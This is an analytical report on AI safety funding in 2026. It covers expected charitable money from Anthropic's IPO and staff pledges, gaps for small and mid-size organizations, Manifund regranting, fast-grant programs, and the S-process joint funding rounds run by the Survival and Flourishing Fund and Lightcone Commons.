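EA Funds takes its forecast from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 essay, she estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. She expected much of the early spending to be on making the transition to advanced AI go well, and thought the next 12 to 18 months would largely determine whether enough organizations existed in time. That period ends between May and November 2027.

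According to The Next Web, Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together held about $370 billion in assets meant for charity. She reached the lower figure of $37 billion a year by assuming that they would give away 10 percent of those assets annually. At that rate, giving $100 billion a year would require $1 trillion in assets. The calculation also assumes that AI companies keep their value and that donors keep their promises to give.

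The 10 percent looks like the weaker assumption. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one speaker says that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. He thinks the estimate could be far too high or far too low. The table applies these rates to the $370 billion. Most of the money may go to other causes, so the table also includes shares for AI safety, which are invented.

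| Given away each year | All causes | AI safety, with a 5% share | AI safety, with a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7B | $185M | $740M |
| 1.5% | $5.6B | $278M | $1.1B |
| 10% | $37B | $1.85B | $7.4B |

Funders' forecasts for AI safety in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. If AI safety received 5 percent of the new donors' giving, that total would double at Ransohoff's rate of giving but grow by only a tenth at the lowest rate. Existing organizations could probably absorb another tenth without much trouble, so the argument that fundable organizations are scarcer than money depends heavily on how quickly the new donors give.

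The assets are also hard to value. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion. KSL put it at $112 billion, based on the price of Anthropic's first public share sale in November. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares started at $83, closed their first day at $97.17 and fell 13 percent on the second. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that they were below $83 by the following Tuesday. A 10 percent fall from the offer price would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $11 billion, six times what the whole AI safety field expects to receive this year.

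### What Anthropic and its staff have given so far

Very little of this money had reached charities by late November 2026:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, to the campaigns of four politicians | $401,250 | Given by March 2026 |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40M | Announced in February and July 2026 |
| Anthropic, to the city of San Francisco | $50M | Given in November 2026 |
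| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $80B in shares | First commitment: $200M to study AI's effect on workers |
| Staff pledges | About $23B in shares | Promised |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | About $53B in shares | Promised |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112B in shares | Promised, but the founders can withdraw |

The $23 billion and $53 billion figures are TechCrunch's estimates, which UA.News repeats in *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each share a newer employee donates. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30.

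The only gifts from Anthropic staff with a published total went to politicians who favor AI regulation, not to AI safety organizations. Employees can give to nonprofits privately, so the total is surely higher. In February, Anthropic gave current and former staff a chance to raise cash by selling up to $6 billion in shares, but Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. The company's own gifts are larger, and the $40 million it gave was for public education and policy work, according to Anthropic (2026).

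Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, some will put their shares in donor-advised funds, where the money can stay for years before reaching a charity. A mid-stage organization with nine months of runway in November 2026 would need its next grant by August 2027, so it can't count on Anthropic's employees for it.

Some organizations turn down available money. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and has declined other donations to protect its impartiality. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, according to Manifund. Epoch AI, however, accepts money from AI companies. A large donation from Anthropic's staff could damage the independence that makes a small group's model evaluations useful.

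### The case for the smallest projects

EA Funds and grantmaking.ai both think the main gap is in small grants, though EA Funds also believes that organizations are scarce. Both can be true if new organizations start with small grants. The grantmaking.ai team expects established funders to absorb much of the coming money and to do well with large grants, familiar grantees and projects already in their networks. The team is concerned about the independent researcher who needs $30,000 to keep working for another few months. A large funder may never hear of such a person, or may take months to answer.

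Small grants are also cheap, so this gap should be easy to fill. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 58 applications that the program did not fund. Funding them all at the program's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $1.7 million, less than one year's budget for an organization at the top of the mid-stage range. An endorsement is better evidence that a project was worth funding than an application alone, though it isn't proof.

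Both programs have a stake in the conclusion. EA Funds was raising money for a fund that makes small early grants, and grantmaking.ai was looking for donors to use its platform. Neither claims to have measured whether mid-sized organizations get what they need.

### The case for established mid-size organizations

According to this argument, a larger total does not help an organization unless it can get some of the money, and funders direct new money to new ideas, large bets and organizations they already know. The Transformative AI Fund will pay an existing organization for a new project but sees little role for itself in supporting established ones. Coefficient's call for founders also favors new teams. Coefficient's largest commitments of 2026 went to a new organization, Resolution, and to two groups it already funded, Redwood and Epoch AI. A four-year-old organization that has done steady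 work with other funders' money has none of these advantages.

Funding can grow even as organizations lose a way to apply for it. When Coefficient closed its call for AI governance proposals to free up staff time, it said it expected its governance giving to keep growing, according to a copy of the notice on Granted AI, a grants directory. The change may lead to better grants overall, but an organization that depended on the call now needs someone at Coefficient to think of it.

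The new donors may rely on relationships too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that knowing the advisers who help wealthy people plan their giving could matter more than knowing Anthropic employees. A ten-person organization seldom has someone whose job is to get to know these advisers. A large organization can hire someone to do it, and a new founder may have connections from a previous job.

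### What the evidence from late 2026 supports

The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Organizations are scarce | The smallest projects go short | Established mid-size organizations go short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | High for any competent organization | Lowest for small requests | Lowest for mid-size groups that funders don't know |
| Waiting times | Short, because funders compete | Longest for small requests | Long for mid-size groups, short for favored founders and grantees |
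| Unspent budgets | Common | Rare among small funds | Rare, because the money goes elsewhere |
| Repeat funding | Easy to get | Easier to get than a first grant | Easy only from a funder that already knows the group |

The clearest evidence on budgets counts against a shortage of organizations, at least for now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round, but it recommended $63 million. Jaan Tallinn's share alone, $34.1 million, exceeded the top of that range. One of the round's three tracks had a forecast of $2 million to $4 million and ended up with more than $31 million. Lightcone Commons first expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. Donors probably wouldn't have exceeded their estimates by so much if they couldn't find enough to fund. However, the totals would look the same if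 donors had lowered their standards.

Manifund reports that its regrantors spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million budget for 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, still had about $3.7 million when it announced its closure, three times what it gave away in 2025. Its managers had other commitments and did not report a lack of good projects. They expected to distribute their part of the balance without lowering the bar much, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. So an unspent budget doesn't necessarily mean that organizations are scarce, since the people who review applications may be scarcer.

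Success rates are less informative. A small fund for research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, which could reflect either a shortage of money or a surplus of weak proposals. Over 95 percent of the applications that the Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluated in past rounds received one of its faster "speculation" grants, but such a grant also guarantees its recipient a place in a round. The rate therefore mostly reflects which applications reached the evaluators and is a poor guide to an ordinary applicant's chances. No comparable rate exists for established organizations asking for $300,000 to $2 million.

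Waiting times give some support to the mid-size explanation. Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round waited at least five months, and Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its open calls for training programs and events, but it approved $10 million for Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. If organizations were so scarce that funders competed for them, ordinary applicants should get quick answers too. However, small applicants to these funders wait as long as mid-sized ones, and some delays have other causes. In 2026, disputes over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process delayed decisions, and some applications that its evaluators had recommended never got through. The Transformative AI Fund had promised figures on its own response times by the end of the year.

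The evidence on who received the extra money is mixed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 31 percent more grants in 2026 than in 2025, and its average grant rose 41 percent to $549,000. More organizations got money, and much of it came in mid-sized amounts, though the totals don't separate established groups from new ones. Coefficient seems to have moved toward fewer, larger grants. Its public lists show 88 grants in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 232 in all of 2025, while its commitments were on course to almost triple. The lists leave out some large grants and may be slow to include others, but more than 100 grants would have to be missing for the number to match the 2025 level.

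The scarcity of fundable organizations is, for now, mostly a forecast about 2027 and later. The best direct evidence of a funding shortage is for small projects, because reviewers endorsed specific ones that their program then did not fund. It remains plausible that established mid-size organizations are also short of money, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger grants weaken that claim, and nobody has published the success rates needed to test it properly.

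### When every funder says no

A simpler explanation is that some established organizations can't raise money because they aren't good enough. Funders may turn down a group just below their bar, as Arkose's did, because they have found a slightly better use for the money. If six funders look at a group separately and all decline, they are probably right. A competent staff and a few years of history don't change this, since a funder should care about what its next dollar will achieve. A fund for such organizations would then support the ones that other funders had correctly rejected.

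But this argument assumes that the six judgments are independent. In the earlier example, half of all applicants are good, and each funder accepts 60 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Suppose the funders share a blind spot and all reject the same quarter of applicants regardless of quality, perhaps because they dislike a type of work. They judge the other applicants independently, and each funder still accepts 60 percent of all good applicants and 20 percent of all bad ones.

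| Refusals in a row | Chance the applicant is good, independent funders | Chance the applicant is good, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 41% |

If funders judge independently, six refusals make it almost certain that the applicant is bad. If they may share the blind spot, the applicant is more likely to be good after six refusals than after two, because six refusals suggest that the blind spot caused them. The applicant is still more likely to be bad than good, so a seventh funder shouldn't make a grant out of sympathy, but it has reason to evaluate the applicant itself, especially if it doesn't share the others' views.

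AI safety funders share people and money. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis. Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund and advises its successor. Both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient and parts of two other funders' rounds. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers struggle to gain confidence in promising ideas that others overlook or consider "low status".

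Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, acknowledged in 2025 that it had been slow to act on its belief that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad AISTOF had already been funding some of that work, and thought it very likely that other donors could find valuable gaps it had missed. Some groups Coefficient turned down during this period may therefore have deserved money. But the delay concerned a type of research, so it would have hurt large and small groups as well as mid-sized ones.

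A mistake shared by funders would create a mid-stage gap only if it were related to an organization's size or age. One such mistake may be the belief that someone else funds established organizations. EA Funds leaves them to institutional funders, grantmaking.ai expects established funders to handle larger grants, and Coefficient puts much of its effort into new organizations and very large commitments. Each choice is reasonable if the other funders cover the middle, but a funder that never reviews mid-stage organizations is unlikely to find out if they don't.

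Donations from AI company staff could bring in people with different opinions. But Transformer expects Coefficient, Longview and Astralis to advise many of the new donors. Astralis's current policy, however, would rule out taking their money. If hundreds of new donors all take the same advice, an organization that existing funders have overlooked will gain little from them. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, also warns that Anthropic's staff and the groups monitoring the company often share a worldview. It thinks PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, is unlikely to get much of the money.

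## Regranting and fast grants

Regranting means giving a budget to chosen people or organizations, who then make grants from it on their own judgement. If existing funders share a blind spot, a new regrantor might still fund the projects they overlook. The FTX Future Fund pioneered the model before FTX collapsed, and Manifund has used it for AI safety since 2023. Other programs make small grants quickly without giving anyone a personal budget.

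### From donor to grantee

Under the process Manifund described when it launched its program, a donor gives money to Manifund, a registered charity, and the donor or Manifund divides it among regrantors. Regrantors look for projects among people they know or among the proposals that anyone can post on Manifund's website, and they publicly explain each grant they recommend. Manifund then checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission before paying it. Manifund says the money can arrive less than a week after the recommendation. Because the details are public, Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

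Manifund asks donors for 5 percent towards its own costs and handles the paperwork in return. This helps donors with donor-advised funds, most of which pay only registered charities. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* explains that these donors can fund independent researchers and companies through Manifund, and invites people with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 to become regrantors with their own money.

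Budgets have varied, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives two plans for the next cycle, depending on how much it raises:

| Cycle | Regrantors | Budget for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, at launch | 14 | $50,000–$400,000 |
| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more |
| 2026, if Manifund raises $2M | 10–15 | $100,000 to start |
| 2026, if Manifund raises $5M | 35 | $200,000 for 15 of them, $50,000 for the other 20 |

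Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* describes a tentative plan to give more than 30 named people $50,000 each if the program raises $2 million. Regrantors who choose grants well can get more. In 2023, Manifund added $50,000 to the budgets of two regrantors whose early grants it admired, according to *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

By July 2026, regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects. Half of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were for about $6,000 or less. The ten largest made up more than 40 percent of the money.

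A public proposal on Manifund has a minimum and a goal. If offers fall short of the minimum, the donors keep their money and the project gets nothing. Once offers reach the minimum, the project can go ahead even if it never reaches its goal. AI Safety Camp's latest minimum was $20,000, so it would have received nothing if donors had offered $15,000, but the full amount if they had offered $25,000. The rule protects donors from paying for part of a project that can't go ahead. It also forces applicants to work out the least they need, so a minimum of $5,000 would be too low for a researcher who needs $30,000 to leave a job.

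### Research organizations and fast grants

FAR.AI regrants as an organization. Its *Grantmaking* page describes a program that uses the $12 million from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers. One recipient, at Berkeley, is trying to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human. Another, at ETH Zurich, studies ways very capable systems could fail, including through corrupted training data.

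FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. It planned to issue public calls later. The program gives someone else a say in how Open Philanthropy's money is spent, but FAR.AI is also short of reviewers. An organization seeking help with its payroll has no obvious way to be considered.

The grantmaking.ai program combines a grant round with a public database of people and organizations seeking money. According to *Find funding fast*, the database is meant to include each project's current funding needs, endorsements and track record. A donor could use it to check whether a group still needs money or who has endorsed it, without researching the group from scratch.

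Grantmaking.ai's first round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* promised priority to applications received by July 13, 2026, and gave July 28 as the target date for decisions. The round also included $100,000 in regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on other applications, which is a cheap way to find new grantmakers. The team hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the round went well, but it had not announced a second round as of November 1.

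BlueDot Impact's grants are the fastest of the larger programs. Manifund gives these figures for November 2026:

| BlueDot program | Size of grant | Time to apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | About 15 minutes | 5 days on average |
| Career transition grants | Generally $20,000–$200,000 | 45 minutes | 12 days on average |
| Seed grants | $20,000–$200,000 over 6–12 months | About 45 minutes | About 4 weeks |

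In the 17 days before November 1, BlueDot's count of rapid grants rose by 104, or about six a day. A new group that spent BlueDot's largest seed grant in six months would be spending at a rate of $400,000 a year, which is within the mid-stage range. BlueDot also offers to introduce recipients to Coefficient and Longview. But seed grants are for new work, so they won't cover an older group's existing salaries.

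### Whether small grants led to larger ones

Timaeus is Manifund's best example of a regrant recipient that later raised more money. In 2023 four regrantors gave its founders $143,200, the group's first research funding, to find out whether a new approach to studying neural networks was worth pursuing. Timaeus later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant.

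Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, says the regrants let it start months earlier. He is also fairly sure that public support from known researchers helped it win later grants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review he wrote as a new member of Manifund's staff, Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found that later money anyway.

Manifund has since treated the $143,000 as if it had bought a stake in Timaeus, and calculated that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the program's budget to date. But the size of a later grant shows how much another funder valued the work, and is weak evidence of what the first grant changed. If Timaeus would otherwise have started a few months late and followed the same path, the regrants only made it start sooner.

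Manifund's other successes vary in how much they owe to regranting:

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Long, who studies whether AI could be conscious | $7,200 in 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M |
| Neuronpedia, which makes tools for studying AI models | $2,500 in 2023 | Grants from several funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | About $38,000 in 2023–24 | Five full-time staff and money from Macroscopic and Coefficient |
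| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | Growth to about 40 people |

ChinaTalk is a persuasive case because two people had been running it part-time on $35,000 a year, and its first outside money came from Manifund. Apollo is much weaker evidence, as Manifund admits, because Apollo already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Manifund chose these cases from a list of 201 projects while it was raising money. Its accounts can also become more favorable over time. In 2026 it wrote that publicity for an $8,000 regrant had led Coefficient to fund the rest of a review of AI safety research. But according to Richardson's account from the previous year, Open Philanthropy added $5,000 and other donors added $12,000.

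The grantmaking.ai round allows a better test, closer to Howell's comparison of narrow winners and losers. In two years, anyone could check whether the funded projects had gone on to raise more than the 58 that reviewers endorsed but the round didn't fund. The reviewers probably funded the projects they liked best, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the grants' effect, but it would still be more informative than a list of successes.

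### Conflicts of interest and thin review

Regranting relies on personal knowledge, which makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind Timaeus, had been Hoogland's mentor. Richardson counts this in the grant's favor, because donors were relying on Hubinger to know things they didn't. But a talented applicant whom Hubinger didn't know would not have had him as an advocate.

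An early dispute was about Manifund's own staff acting as regrantors. In 2023, the founder and his wife, an engineer at Manifund, each had $50,000 to regrant, and an anonymous commenter thought this looked corrupt given her lack of experience. The founder replied that they needed to make real grants to build a good website for regrantors, and invited readers to judge the grants themselves. His wife agreed that it looked bad but thought it was the right decision, and said their main donor had known in advance. Another reader suggested that $10,000 would have been enough for testing.

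The largest disputed grant was $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave from his regranting budget to one of the center's own projects, a publication called AI Frontiers. Richardson thought the project was promising but a poor use of regranting, since a donor who wanted to support the center could have done so directly. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a few weeks old, and suggested judging him on an earlier grant, which produced a widely used test of AI models' hazardous knowledge. That is a good defense of his judgement, but a donor who wanted him to find other people's projects could still be dissatisfied.

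Critics also worried that regrantors would all know the same people. In 2023 Manifund agreed that its first group of regrantors was too concentrated in the United States, especially the San Francisco Bay Area, and asked for candidates from elsewhere. A regrantor in Latin America replied that his location had almost no effect on what he funded. In a sign of some progress, Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, received $150,000 in 2026, the second-largest total of the cycle. However, all of it came from one regrantor, who had relied heavily on his colleagues' opinions.

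These programs also have fewer independent judges than their number suggests. All three reviewers for grantmaking.ai were Manifund regrantors, and one of them, Marcus Abramovitch, also leads the Falcon Fund. An applicant who fails to convince this small group could be turned down by all three programs.

Grants can get little review because one person may decide alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 to develop a test of advanced AI, and the public proposal included very little detail about it for confidentiality reasons. Richardson feared that such tests help companies make AI more capable, and he couldn't tell whether this one would. A commenter who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund preferred its practice of averaging several people's votes. Manifund's founder replied that teamwork takes time and that speed matters more for small grants, perhaps those under $20,000. This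 is a reasonable argument for small grants, but Epoch's grant was ten times that threshold.

Reviewers in fast rounds have less time for each application. The grantmaking.ai team screened out 143 applications. If three reviewers had split the remaining 438 equally, each would have had to read about ten a day between the priority deadline and the target date. A mistake at this scale costs at most $50,000, but it would be much harder to defend if the same reviewers were deciding which organizations could make payroll for a year.

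### Paying for an organization that needs $750,000 a year

The number of regrantors it would take to cover $750,000 depends on the size of their budgets and how much of them they would commit to one organization:

| Budget for each regrantor | If each gives everything | If each gives half | If each gives a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| $100,000 | 8 | 15 | 38 |
| $200,000 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
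| $400,000 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The 13 regrantors of the 2025 cycle gave away about $150,000 each. If each one who agreed committed half of that, it would take ten of them to cover this budget, and the organization would receive more than a third of the program's money. If they decided independently and each had a 50 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of getting at least ten would be less than 5 percent. If each had an 80 percent chance, the attempt would still fail a quarter of the time. The $365,000 that regrantors gave Forethought would have paid for less than half of this budget.

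Getting ten regrantors to agree would also take a lot of organizing. One of them would need to review the organization thoroughly and publish the results so the other nine didn't have to repeat the work. This happened on a small scale with Timaeus, where two regrantors added money because Hubinger had endorsed it. But regrantors who rely on a leader no longer judge independently. All ten would also need to have money left at the same time. Setting a $750,000 minimum on the proposal would reassure each regrantor that their share wouldn't be wasted, but the organization would get nothing if the total reached only $700,000. All of this would have to happen again a year later.

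Regrantors may also wait for each other to fund a group. Manifund's founder remembers a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, when everyone thought the groups were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should pay for them. He would like regrantors to behave more like early investors, who compete to invest in promising companies.

Larger budgets would make this easier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make speculation grants, according to Manifund. Two of them together could in principle cover the $750,000.

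Manifund's regrantors are better suited to small grants, partly because they review them in their spare time. Manifund would like each to spend at least five hours a month on the work. At that minimum, a regrantor who gives away $150,000 in a year grants $2,500 per hour of work, a sixth of the rate Muehlhauser expects from a new grantmaker at Coefficient. By the earlier calculation, a three-day review is then worthwhile for grants above $60,000, compared with $360,000 at Coefficient. Regranting therefore makes much smaller grants worth reviewing, but it does not increase the maximum grant size.

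Manifund doesn't intend its regrantors to fill the mid-stage gap. In 2025 it told them that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were better placed to fund an organization's yearly plans, and that a group which had raised over $1 million should already be known to large funders. Some groups can't rely on those funders, though. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management. He defended the grant by pointing out that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money and so had few alternatives. Richardson still listed it among the poor fits for regranting, because SaferAI had other funders and he feared it was growing faster than its leaders could manage.

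Apart Research's appeal shows how much regranting can do for an organization of this size. Four regrantors gave it $115,000, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo, and other donors on the site brought the total to $135,000. The regrantors could decide in days, which suited a group about to run out of money, but at Apart's planned rate of spending, the $135,000 would have lasted less than two months.

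Loans may be more useful to some mid-stage organizations. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, used Manifund to lend $400,000 to the research group Ink & Switch, which had been struggling with cash flow. The loan is twice the largest regrant of the 2025 cycle and would cover a $750,000 annual budget for more than six months. An organization waiting for an approved grant could easily repay a loan like this, but without such a grant it would only be adding debt to its other problems.

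## Pooled funds and joint funding rounds

An organization that needs $750,000 a year might have to persuade ten of Manifund's regrantors separately. A pooled fund combines several donors' money under one team or procedure, so it could pay the whole sum after a single decision. In a joint funding round, donors keep control of their money but decide at the same time and split the cost of any grant that more than one of them wants to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both run joint rounds using a procedure called the S-process.

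### How the S-process divides the money

The S stands for "simulation", because funders can try many ways of delegating their money before they settle on one. Evaluators read the applications, and each draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good another dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls this curve a marginal utility function. Funders draw similar curves for the evaluators to show how much they trust each one.

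An algorithm then distributes the money, with the evaluators taking turns (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Let *v*(*x*) be the value an evaluator puts on one more dollar for an applicant that already has *x* dollars from the round. On each turn, the evaluator's next dollar goes to the applicant with the highest *v*(*x*). Because *x* includes money from all evaluators, no evaluator pays for something that another has already covered.

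Suppose Ana has $900,000 to give and Ben has $300,000. Ana trusts an evaluator called Ravi most, but only for his first $600,000, since she expects his later choices to be weaker. She leaves the other $300,000 to Sara, and Ben leaves everything to Sara. Ravi and Sara then have $600,000 each to divide among an audit group that wants $800,000, a training course that wants $300,000 and a policy newsletter that wants $200,000. They value each dollar as follows:

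| Use of the money | Ravi | Sara |
|---|---|---|
| Audit group, first $400,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Audit group, next $400,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Training course, $300,000 | 8 | 5 |
| Policy newsletter, $200,000 | 3 | 9 |

The algorithm gives these results, with both evaluators spending at the same rate:

| Each gives | Ravi chooses | Sara chooses | Audit group has | Course has | Newsletter has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
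| $200,000 | Audit group (10) | Newsletter (9) | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | Audit group (10) | Audit group (7) | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| $150,000 | Course (8) | Course (5) | $400,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| $150,000 | Audit group (6) | Audit group (4) | $700,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The audit group gets $700,000, with $450,000 coming through Ravi and $250,000 through Sara. Ana provides all of Ravi's money and half of Sara's, so she pays $575,000 and Ben pays $125,000. If Ben had followed Sara's advice alone, he would have paid for the newsletter and had only $100,000 left for the audit group.

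The S-process suits mid-sized requests because evaluators judge the value of each additional dollar instead of accepting or rejecting the whole request. An organization with a strong core program and a weaker expansion plan can get money for the core, even though an ordinary funder might refuse the entire request.

An algorithm that assigns each dollar to wherever it would do the most good works less well when money is useful only in large amounts. If an audit group needs two specialists before it can audit anything, the first salary does little good without the second, so the algorithm may spend everything elsewhere. Evaluators can correct for this by drawing the group's marginal value curve as if the two salaries were one purchase, but they have to know about the problem.

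The Survival and Flourishing Fund also creates an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the real evaluators' curves. In the example, the newsletter's average value would be 6, below the first half of the audit group's request (8.5) and the course (6.5). A funder who follows the average therefore supports what most evaluators like, while one who follows Sara supports her favourite first.

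### Lightcone Commons

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) opened the S-process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. His organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the discussion forum LessWrong and had helped build the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and planned another round every three months.

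Funders who want the same grant split it in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the keener one pays the rest. The table applies the rule to the tentative list of first-round funders, supposing that all of them want to give the same organization $800,000:

| Funder | Planned contribution | Share of the $800,000 |
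|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M | $329,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M | $165,000 |
| An anonymous donor | at least $3M | $99,000 |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2M | $66,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M | $66,000 |
| ARM Fund, which works on AI risk | about $2M | $66,000 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 | $6,600 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 | $3,300 |

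Each of them would spend 3.3 percent of their money on the organization. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on others giving $10 million, and they planned to give about $14.3 million.

The rule addresses the standoff between Alice and Bob, who each hoped the other would pay for a group they both liked. Lightcone Commons points out that investors want to be first into a good project because they get more equity for their money, whereas donors want to be last. Under the rule, Alice and Bob would each pay half if their budgets were equal. Alice could still do better by pretending to care less about the group, and the algorithm couldn't detect it. But funders and evaluators can normally see each other's rankings, any change lets the others revise theirs, and the round closes only when every funder approves the result. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) thinks people can game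 the process somewhat, but not without making it obvious. He writes a newsletter about AI and evaluates applications for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Funders pay 5 percent on top of each grant, with discounts for the largest. Lightcone Commons keeps 3 percent, and 2 percent goes to the evaluators who recommended the grant. An $800,000 grant would bring evaluators $16,000, close to the $18,000 that a three-day review cost in the earlier example, while a $30,000 grant would bring only $600. The fee would therefore cover most of the cost of a careful review for a mid-sized request, but little of it for a small one.

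Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, and recommendations were due around October 23. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided. The expected total of about $45 million would pay for about 82 grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average size. The $275,000 for Manifold Markets falls just below the mid-stage range. A full count of the grants in that range depends on what participants disclose, because funders and evaluators choose whether to publish their decisions, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*.

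An organization that applied on August 24 would wait until about January 23, 2027 for an answer, and perhaps another month for the money. At $83,000 a month, the audit group would spend about $500,000 in those six months. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

Funders can also give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend immediately. This could keep a group that is close to missing payroll running until the next round. If a grantor gives a group $100,000 and the next round awards the group $600,000, the first $100,000 of the award repays the grantor. If the round gives the group nothing, the grantor loses the money, though funders may cover part of the loss if the group came close to being funded.

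### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 across all its rounds and tracks. It recommended 115 grants totaling $63 million in its main round alone, an average of $549,000 each.

About half of these grants may have been for $300,000 or more. In the fund's AI safety grants up to 2023, the median was 55 percent of the average. The same ratio would put the 2026 median at $304,000, with about 58 grants at least that large. Some of those were probably above $2 million, and some went to causes other than AI. Large organizations will also have received some of the mid-sized grants, as Apollo did in 2024. But even if only 20 of the 58 went to mid-stage AI safety organizations, the round would be one of their most important sources of money.

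The evaluators were badly short of time. According to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026), the main track had six evaluators, and two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness, had three each. The fund asks each evaluator for about 30 hours. Even after an initial screening, Zvi had more than 200 applications to consider, so 30 hours would have allowed about nine minutes for each. He spent more than 30 hours, as he always has, but still thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

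If all 12 evaluators had kept to 30 hours, they would have allocated about $175,000 per hour, not counting the time of the people who did the screening. That is nearly 12 times the rate Muehlhauser expects of a new grantmaker at Coefficient. The process moves money efficiently, but while evaluators can recognize a familiar organization in nine minutes, that gives them very little time to understand a new one. Competent groups that no evaluator has worked with are the most likely to suffer.

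Zvi also thought the opportunities were much better than in past rounds, and would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more money. But this is one evaluator's opinion of the whole list, so it is weak evidence about mid-sized requests in particular.

Lightcone Commons tries to relieve the strain by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, but an unusual application may then get no serious attention. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at least one evaluator is supposed to investigate each application that reaches the round. Lightcone Commons has also dropped the requirement for a preliminary "speculation" grant.

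### Managed funds and funding circles

In a managed fund, donors give money and a professional team chooses the grants. Longview's Frontier AI Fund, AISTOF, and the funds of Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who promise to donate, all work this way. AISTOF's manager made the loan to Ink & Switch, and a managed fund can provide that kind of help without waiting for the next round. However, AISTOF's 2025 grants through Manifund averaged well below the middle range.

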